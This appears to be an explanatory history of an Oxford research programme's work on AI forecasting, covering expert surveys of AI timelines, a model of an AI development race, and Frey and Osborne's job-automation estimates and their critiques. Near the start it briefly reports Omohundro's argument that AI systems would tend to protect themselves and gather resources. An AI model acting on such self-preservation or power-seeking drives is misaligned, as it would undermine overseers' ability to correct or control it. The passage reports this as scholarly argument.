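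The remaining case studies cover philosophical arguments. One is John Searle's claim that a program could behave as if it understood Chinese without understanding anything. Another is Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, which closely resembles Bostrom's instrumental convergence. Armstrong and his co-authors thought it nearly certain that AI systems could develop such drives. They were less sure that most would develop them, since many humans have goals but don't pursue power or self-improvement. That stronger claim needs further assumptions, for instance that an AI's goals will be simpler than human morality.

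### The survey of AI researchers

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In their questionnaire, dated September 2012, they promised to publish the results on the programme's website. The survey's link to the programme is therefore better documented than that of the database study, which gives Armstrong's affiliation only as FHI.

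They invited four groups between late 2012 and May 2013.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, December 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |
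| The 100 most-cited living AI researchers | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 |

The overall medians were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. People from the conferences on general intelligence gave 72 of the 170 answers and made the 50% date earlier; every other group's median for that date was between 2048 and 2050. The medians exclude anyone who answered "never", as 28 people did for the 90% question.

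Respondents thought it 75% likely that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of reaching this level. On average they gave a 31% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. The groups differed most on the chance of an existential catastrophe, which the general-intelligence group put at 24% and the most-cited researchers at 8%.

People who found the questions silly may not have answered them. Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom responded by choosing 28 non-respondents at random and personally pressing them to answer. Only three did, and their predicted dates were no evidence that non-respondents expected AI later. Müller and Bostrom accepted that three people could not settle the matter, and the other 25 may have shared Dreyfus's opinion.

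Oren Etzioni, who led an AI research institute in Seattle, ran a rival survey in 2016. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67.5% of his 80 respondents expected superintelligence in more than 25 years and 25% said never. He took this as evidence that experts did not see AI as a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked about threats, and that his respondents' dates agreed with those in the earlier survey. They also quoted Bostrom's view that the medians in his own survey gave too little weight to later dates.

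Later surveys dealt with non-response more systematically. In a 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents, described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers paid people to take part and kept the topic vague in the invitation. The vague invitation should reduce the problem Dreyfus illustrated, since people could not so easily refuse because of the subject.

### The old dates and the forecasts of late 2026

Some forecasters now expect very capable AI much sooner than 2040. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers slow down substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

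If they are right, the survey's middle date will have been more than a decade late. That wouldn't make the typical respondent's forecast bad, because someone who gives a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040 has allowed a substantial chance of arrival by 2028. AI's failure to meet the definition by 2022 doesn't count against a 10% forecast either. A single event can't show whether such probabilities were well judged, and this event has no date yet.

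The two forecasts also define the AI differently. Müller and Bostrom asked about AI that could carry out most human professions, which include a lot of physical work, as well as a typical person. Lifland and his co-authors set the standard higher, at the level of top experts, but describe the result as the automation of all white-collar work. An AI could meet one definition years before the other.

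A forecast for next year doesn't fit the old habit of placing AI about twenty years away, but that doesn't make it accurate, since the Dartmouth group also expected quick results. Forecasters now get some of the feedback that was missing in 2014, which is a better reason to take today's forecasts more seriously. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their published scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Todd found that most other forecasts of the past 18 months had been too slow. He himself had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September.

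Forecasters can use this kind of feedback to correct their models, but it tests only predictions about intermediate steps. Their predicted dates can still change quickly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Three months later they shortened them sharply, mainly because of an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up work at one company. Under their most aggressive August model, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4%.

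### A model of an AI race

Some predictions about AI do not involve dates. In the FHI report *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked what would happen if several teams raced to build the first powerful AI and could go faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, which ranges from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

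Suppose the teams' capabilities vary between 0 and 1, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The safety level at which no team gains by changing its own is then 1/n, where n is the number of teams. With two teams the chance of disaster is 50%, and with five it is 80%. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance rises from 50% to about 67%, because a close rival gives the leader a reason to take less care.

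Adding teams can make the race safer, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and shouldn't be read as forecasts. The model is more useful for comparing policies. For example, building trust between rivals always helps in the model, because a team that minds losing less has less reason to take risks.

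### Later careers

Armstrong stayed at FHI after the programme ended and worked on how to design AI systems that let people correct them. He later co-founded Aligned AI, a company that set out to turn such research into products.

Sotala moved from MIRI to research on long-term risks, including the risk of advanced technology causing suffering on a very large scale. He has also written about models of the mind, particularly the idea that it consists of many interacting parts with different aims.

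Müller brought his conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI to Oxford in September 2013, where he and Bostrom discussed their survey with the participants. He also edited the volume in which the survey appeared. He later became a professor at Eindhoven University of Technology and then took a chair in the philosophy and ethics of AI at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg.

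## Frey and Osborne: which jobs computers could take over

Müller and Bostrom had asked when machines would be able to do most human professions. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist in the programme, and Maike Osborne, a machine-learning researcher in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, asked whether computers could take over each profession using technology that existed or soon would. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk.

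### The workshop and the question

In early 2013, Michael A. Osborne's department and the programme hosted a workshop on "Machines and Employment", where machine-learning researchers discussed which tasks computers could do. Frey and Osborne finished *The Future of Employment* that September. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* accepted the paper in August 2016 and published it in 2017.

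The programme has a fairly good claim to the paper. One of the two authors came from the programme, and Frey and Osborne thanked it for co-hosting the workshop. They also thanked Armstrong, Bostrom, Dewey, Müller, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Sandberg for suggestions. The School presents the paper as the programme's research, though FHI also listed it on its own website.

Economists at the time mostly sorted work by whether it was routine. They held that computers replaced people only in tasks that followed explicit rules, such as bookkeeping. In 2004 two of the economists behind this theory gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of something too complicated to reduce to rules. Six years later Google announced that it had built self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne concluded that a program with enough data could learn patterns nobody knew how to write down, so they looked for the remaining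 obstacles to automation.

Frey and Osborne found three bottlenecks to computerisation. The first was perception and manipulation, since robots were bad at recognising and handling irregular objects in cluttered places such as homes. Companies could sometimes get round this by changing the surroundings, as Kiva Systems did by putting bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could work out where they were. The second was creative intelligence. Programs could already produce endless new drawings and tunes, but nobody could say precisely enough which ones were worth having. The third was social intelligence, which people need to negotiate, persuade or care for someone.

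Frey and Osborne put the idea into a standard economic model, in which output Q is

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

Here L_S is labour in tasks that computers can do, C is computers, L_NS is labour in tasks that a bottleneck protects, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the protected tasks matter. Because L_S and C are added together, a computer can replace a worker in the first kind of task. As computers get cheaper, workers move into protected tasks. Frey and Osborne used this equation to decide what to measure in each occupation, namely how much of each bottleneck it contains. They did not try to estimate the equation itself.

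### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

Frey and Osborne took their data from O*NET, an online database developed for the US Department of Labor. It describes the tasks of each occupation in words and scores the abilities and skills the work requires. After matching these data to employment figures for 2010, they had 702 occupations covering 138 million jobs, or about 97% of US employment.

Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, chose 70 occupations they felt confident about and read the task descriptions. They gave an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming plenty of data was available, and a 0 otherwise. In *Behind the headline number* (2019), a critique, the Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland counted 37 occupations that got a 1.

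Frey and Osborne then took nine O*NET scores for every occupation:

- for perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often people work in cramped spaces
- for creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- for social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

O*NET illustrates its levels with examples, such as screwing in a light bulb for a low level of manual dexterity and performing open-heart surgery for a high level.

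A program called a Gaussian process classifier learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the nine scores went with the labels. It gives each occupation a number f, on the assumption that occupations with similar scores should have similar values of f, and converts this into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 means 50%, an f of 2 means 88%, and an f of −2 means 12%. Since the classifier allows for errors in the labels, its predictions can differ from them, as they did for waiters and surveyors.

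| Occupation | Label by hand | Probability | Risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational therapists | – | 0.28% | Low |
| Lawyers | Not automatable | 3.5% | Low |
| Mathematicians | – | 4.7% | Low |
| Surveyors | Automatable | 38% | Medium |
| Economists | Not automatable | 43% | Medium |
| Delivery and light truck drivers | Automatable | 69% | Medium |
| Heavy truck drivers | – | 79% | High |
| Waiters and waitresses | Not automatable | 94% | High |
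| Paralegals and legal assistants | Automatable | 94% | High |
| Telemarketers | – | 99% | High |

To test the classifier, they trained it on a random half of the labelled occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. On their measure, a perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Theirs scored 0.894, against 0.827 for a simpler linear model. The experts' labels therefore followed a consistent pattern in the nine scores, but consistently wrong labels could have produced the same result. The University of Oxford's own account of the work, *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, reasonably describes the results as "at least self-consistent".

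### What the 47% means

Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if its probability of computerisation was above 0.7 and as low risk if it was below 0.3. High-risk occupations made up 47% of US employment, or about 65 million jobs, medium-risk occupations 19% and low-risk occupations 33%.

The total number of jobs at risk depends a good deal on the cutoff. An occupation of one million workers with a probability of 71% adds a million jobs, while one of the same size at 69% adds none. If Frey and Osborne had weighted jobs by probability instead, these two occupations would have added 710,000 and 690,000. They gave both delivery drivers and housekeeping cleaners a probability of 69%, just below the cutoff.

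Most workers in transport, office support and manufacturing were in the high-risk group, along with many in sales, construction and services. Jobs with higher pay and better-educated workers tended to have lower probabilities of automation. In recent decades, by contrast, computers had mainly replaced people in the middle of the pay scale. Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace low-paid workers next, and said these workers would need creative and social skills to find other work. After that, they expected automation to slow until engineers overcame the remaining bottlenecks.

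The 47% figure covers what would be technically possible with the jobs that existed in 2010. It leaves out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs, so it is not a forecast of unemployment. It has no firm date either. Frey and Osborne cited Armstrong and Sotala's study of AI predictions to explain why they avoided saying how long the bottlenecks would last.

Frey and Osborne were less careful elsewhere in the paper. They suggested a timescale of "perhaps a decade or two", called the probability scale "a rough timeline", and wrote that computers were likely to replace people in high-probability occupations relatively soon. In a later article, *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) insisted that the study "wasn't even a prediction". That is a fair description of the 47% figure, but readers of the original paper could reasonably have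 taken the figure as a prediction.

Many people did take it that way, and the number spread quickly. In 2015 the BBC used the estimates in an online tool called "Will a robot take your job?", which had 1.3 million views on its first day. President Obama's economic advisers matched the probabilities to hourly wages and argued for more training. The Bank of England's chief economist used the method to estimate that up to 15 million British jobs were at risk. The university, which collected these examples for the national research assessment, also reports that the paper had been cited 7,625 times by August 2020.

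### Are jobs too varied to automate whole?

The best-known objection is that employers automate tasks, and a job consists of many tasks. Two people with the same job title may do different tasks, and a machine that does half of someone's work doesn't necessarily replace that person. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, redid the estimate with an international survey that asked individual workers what they did at work. They modelled how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with workers' tasks and other characteristics, then used the model to predict each person's probability of automation. Only 9% of American workers had a probability above 70%. The average share across 21 countries was also 9%, with 6% in South Korea and 12% in Austria.

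Their examples include bookkeeping and accounting clerks, to whom Frey and Osborne had given a 98% probability of automation. Only 24% of these clerks worked with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne had put at 92%, the share was 4%. Contact with people doesn't always protect a job, though. Cashiers deal with customers face to face, and shops have replaced many of them with self-service tills.

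In 2018 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published another estimate in *Automation, skills use and training*. It put the share of jobs with a more than 70% chance of being automated at 14% across 32 countries. That is more than 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018).

Osborne and Frey replied to both studies. They pointed out that Arntz and her co-authors had included workers' sex, education and income in their model, so an accountant with a doctorate in sociology would look safer from automation than a colleague without one. This is a good criticism, because an accountant's degree doesn't affect whether a machine can do the accounts.

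The OECD researchers had left such things out too, so Osborne and Frey had to explain the gap between the OECD's estimate of 14% and their own of 47% in another way. They doubted that truck drivers' work varied enough between employers to account for it, and complained that the OECD had published no figures showing that it did. Frey repeated the complaint to the New Statesman (2020) two years later. They also argued that firms reorganise work to suit a new machine. Farm labourers in 1900 had different tasks depending on soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually bought tractors. This argument is more persuasive over a period of fifty years than over ten.

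Some of the gap comes from the 70% cut-off. In the OECD study, another 32% of jobs had probabilities between 50% and 70%, and the median job had a probability of 48%. A 50% cut-off would raise the OECD's share from 14% to 46%, and Frey and Osborne's to 66% at most, because only 19% of jobs were in their medium group. The two studies' estimates differ less for the typical job than the headlines suggest, and more in how many jobs are near-certain to be automatable.

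Osborne and Frey's last argument was that their model predicted the experts' labels better than the OECD's did. This helps only if the labels were right, and Coelli and Borland give reasons to doubt them. The experts labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the job includes interpreting records, interviewing staff and giving advice. They also assumed that plenty of data was available, which ignores the work of collecting it, a large part of many skilled jobs. People who build a technology may also overrate what it can do. All the later estimates that used these labels, including the lower ones, have the same weakness.

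### The reappraisal after generative AI

Ten years after the first paper, when programs such as GPT-4 could write fluent text, Frey and Osborne reassessed their three bottlenecks in the *Brown Journal of World Affairs*. They found that AI could do more kinds of work than before, but that all three bottlenecks remained in some form. The Oxford Martin School summarises their reassessment in *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets*.

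The social one had changed most. In 2013 they thought even a text conversation was too hard for a computer, and noted that chat programs kept failing to pass as human in an annual contest. By 2023 they thought meeting people in person was what protected a job. "If a task can be done remotely, it can also be potentially automated," Frey said. He expected long-standing relationships to stay with humans and brief, transactional ones to be easier to automate.

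Frey and Osborne still argued that AI is weak at creative work because it does best when someone can specify a goal, such as a high score in a video game, and nobody can do that for something entirely new. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs". Osborne stressed the consequences of errors in physical work and expected companies to use generative AI in customer service and warehouses before they trusted it with driving, where "we can't accept mistakes".

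The reappraisal also describes a different way workers might lose out. If AI can turn a poor writer into an average one, more people can do the work, and established writers may earn less even if nobody automates their jobs. The 2013 probabilities could not reflect this because they measured only the chance that a machine could take over an occupation completely.

### How the ranking has held up

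Several researchers have checked whether occupations that Frey and Osborne gave high probabilities later lost jobs. Frey and Osborne never claimed to predict total employment, so the fair test is whether the riskier occupations did worse than the others. Coelli and Borland ran this test for the United States from 2013 to 2018. Frey and Osborne had set out to improve on the distinction between routine and non-routine work, but once Coelli and Borland accounted for how routine each occupation was, the probabilities did not help explain which occupations did worse.

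ITIF, a US technology think tank, extended the comparison to 2021 in *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022). It found only a weak correlation (0.26) between risk and job loss, with risk accounting for about 7% of the differences between occupations. Employment of insurance underwriters, rated at 99% risk, had grown by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, the occupation rated safest, had fallen by 8.9%. A paper from the EU training agency Cedefop, *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation*, also found that occupations once rated fully automatable were more likely to have slow or negative growth.

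These studies mostly cover the years before generative AI. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, looked at US jobs and wages from 2019 to 2024. Alongside the old probabilities, they used a newer measure of where AI is useful, based on what people do with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They did so partly because of renewed concern that earlier forecasts had missed some occupations exposed to AI.

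The ranking gives grounds for that concern. Writers are at 3.8%, developers of software applications at 4.2% and graphic designers at 8.2%, all well within the low-risk group. They can all work remotely, so by Frey's 2023 rule their tasks are now potentially automatable. Roofers, who can't work remotely, are at 90%. The low figure for software developers is especially odd, because Frey and Osborne wrote in the same paper that computers might soon be able to do much of software engineers' work. Their classifier rated the job low-risk because it required originality.

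Mathematicians, at 4.7%, are the clearest example. Frey and Osborne attributed their low score to the creativity needed to develop new principles, but Todd reported that AI now solves important open problems. This fits the other half of their argument fairly well, because a proof is either correct or not, so a program has a definite target even when the result is new. Frey and Osborne treated all originality alike, but whether anyone can check the answer seems to matter a great deal.

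As a guide to what computers can do, the ranking is now least accurate for highly educated people who work at a screen, the group it rated safest. This doesn't show that mathematicians or programmers will lose their jobs, and records that end in 2024 are not enough to determine how the AI of 2026 will affect employment.

### Later careers

While in the programme, Frey also worked with the economist Thor Berger on how technological change affects cities. The programme's list of publications includes a study of whether the computer revolution shifted the fortunes of US cities and another on the growth of new industries in them.

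Research on jobs then got its own programme, the Oxford Martin Programme on Technology and Employment, which reissued Frey and Osborne's paper under its name. Exeter College, Oxford's *Professor Maike Osborne* lists her as the programme's co-director. The programme and a sister programme funded by the bank Citi joined an EU-funded project on technology and inequality, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on Technological and Economic Change*. By 2020 Frey was directing the School's Future of Work Programme. He is also Dieter Schwarz Associate Professor of AI and Work at the Oxford Internet Institute and a fellow of Mansfield College.

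Frey has since turned more to history. The 2013 paper already opened with a long account of resistance to machines, including the story of William Lee, who invented a knitting machine in 1589 but failed to get a patent because Elizabeth I feared it would make her subjects beggars. Frey then wrote a book about the history of automation and labour, *The Technology Trap* (2019). His latest book, *How Progress Ends* (2025), was a finalist for the Lionel Gelber Prize and the Financial Times business book award, according to Wikiwand's *Carl Benedikt Frey*.

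Osborne stayed in machine learning, where her methods have helped astronomers find distant planets and self-driving cars detect when roadworks have made their maps wrong, according to the University of Oxford's *Maike Osborne*. Giving evidence to a House of Commons committee on robotics and AI in 2016, she warned that even creative jobs might be at risk in the long term, and that new occupations might pay too little to make up for the old ones. She now directs a doctoral training centre in autonomous systems and co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to ELLIS Oxford's *Maike Osborne*.

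Osborne's recent work is closer to Bostrom's concerns than to the jobs study. In the Future of Life Institute's *Maike Osborne*, she calls AI "a real existential threat" and says that researchers' ability to build AI systems is improving faster than their ability to measure them. She founded the Bayesian Governance Lab at Oxford to work on this problem. Among other things, the lab studies how soon, and with what confidence, anyone could tell that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors.

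She wants claims about an AI system to state their uncertainty, assumptions and expiry date, because the system keeps changing. The 2013 paper gave every occupation a probability and stated many of its assumptions, but it had no expiry date, and people were still quoting the 47% long after the technology behind it had changed.
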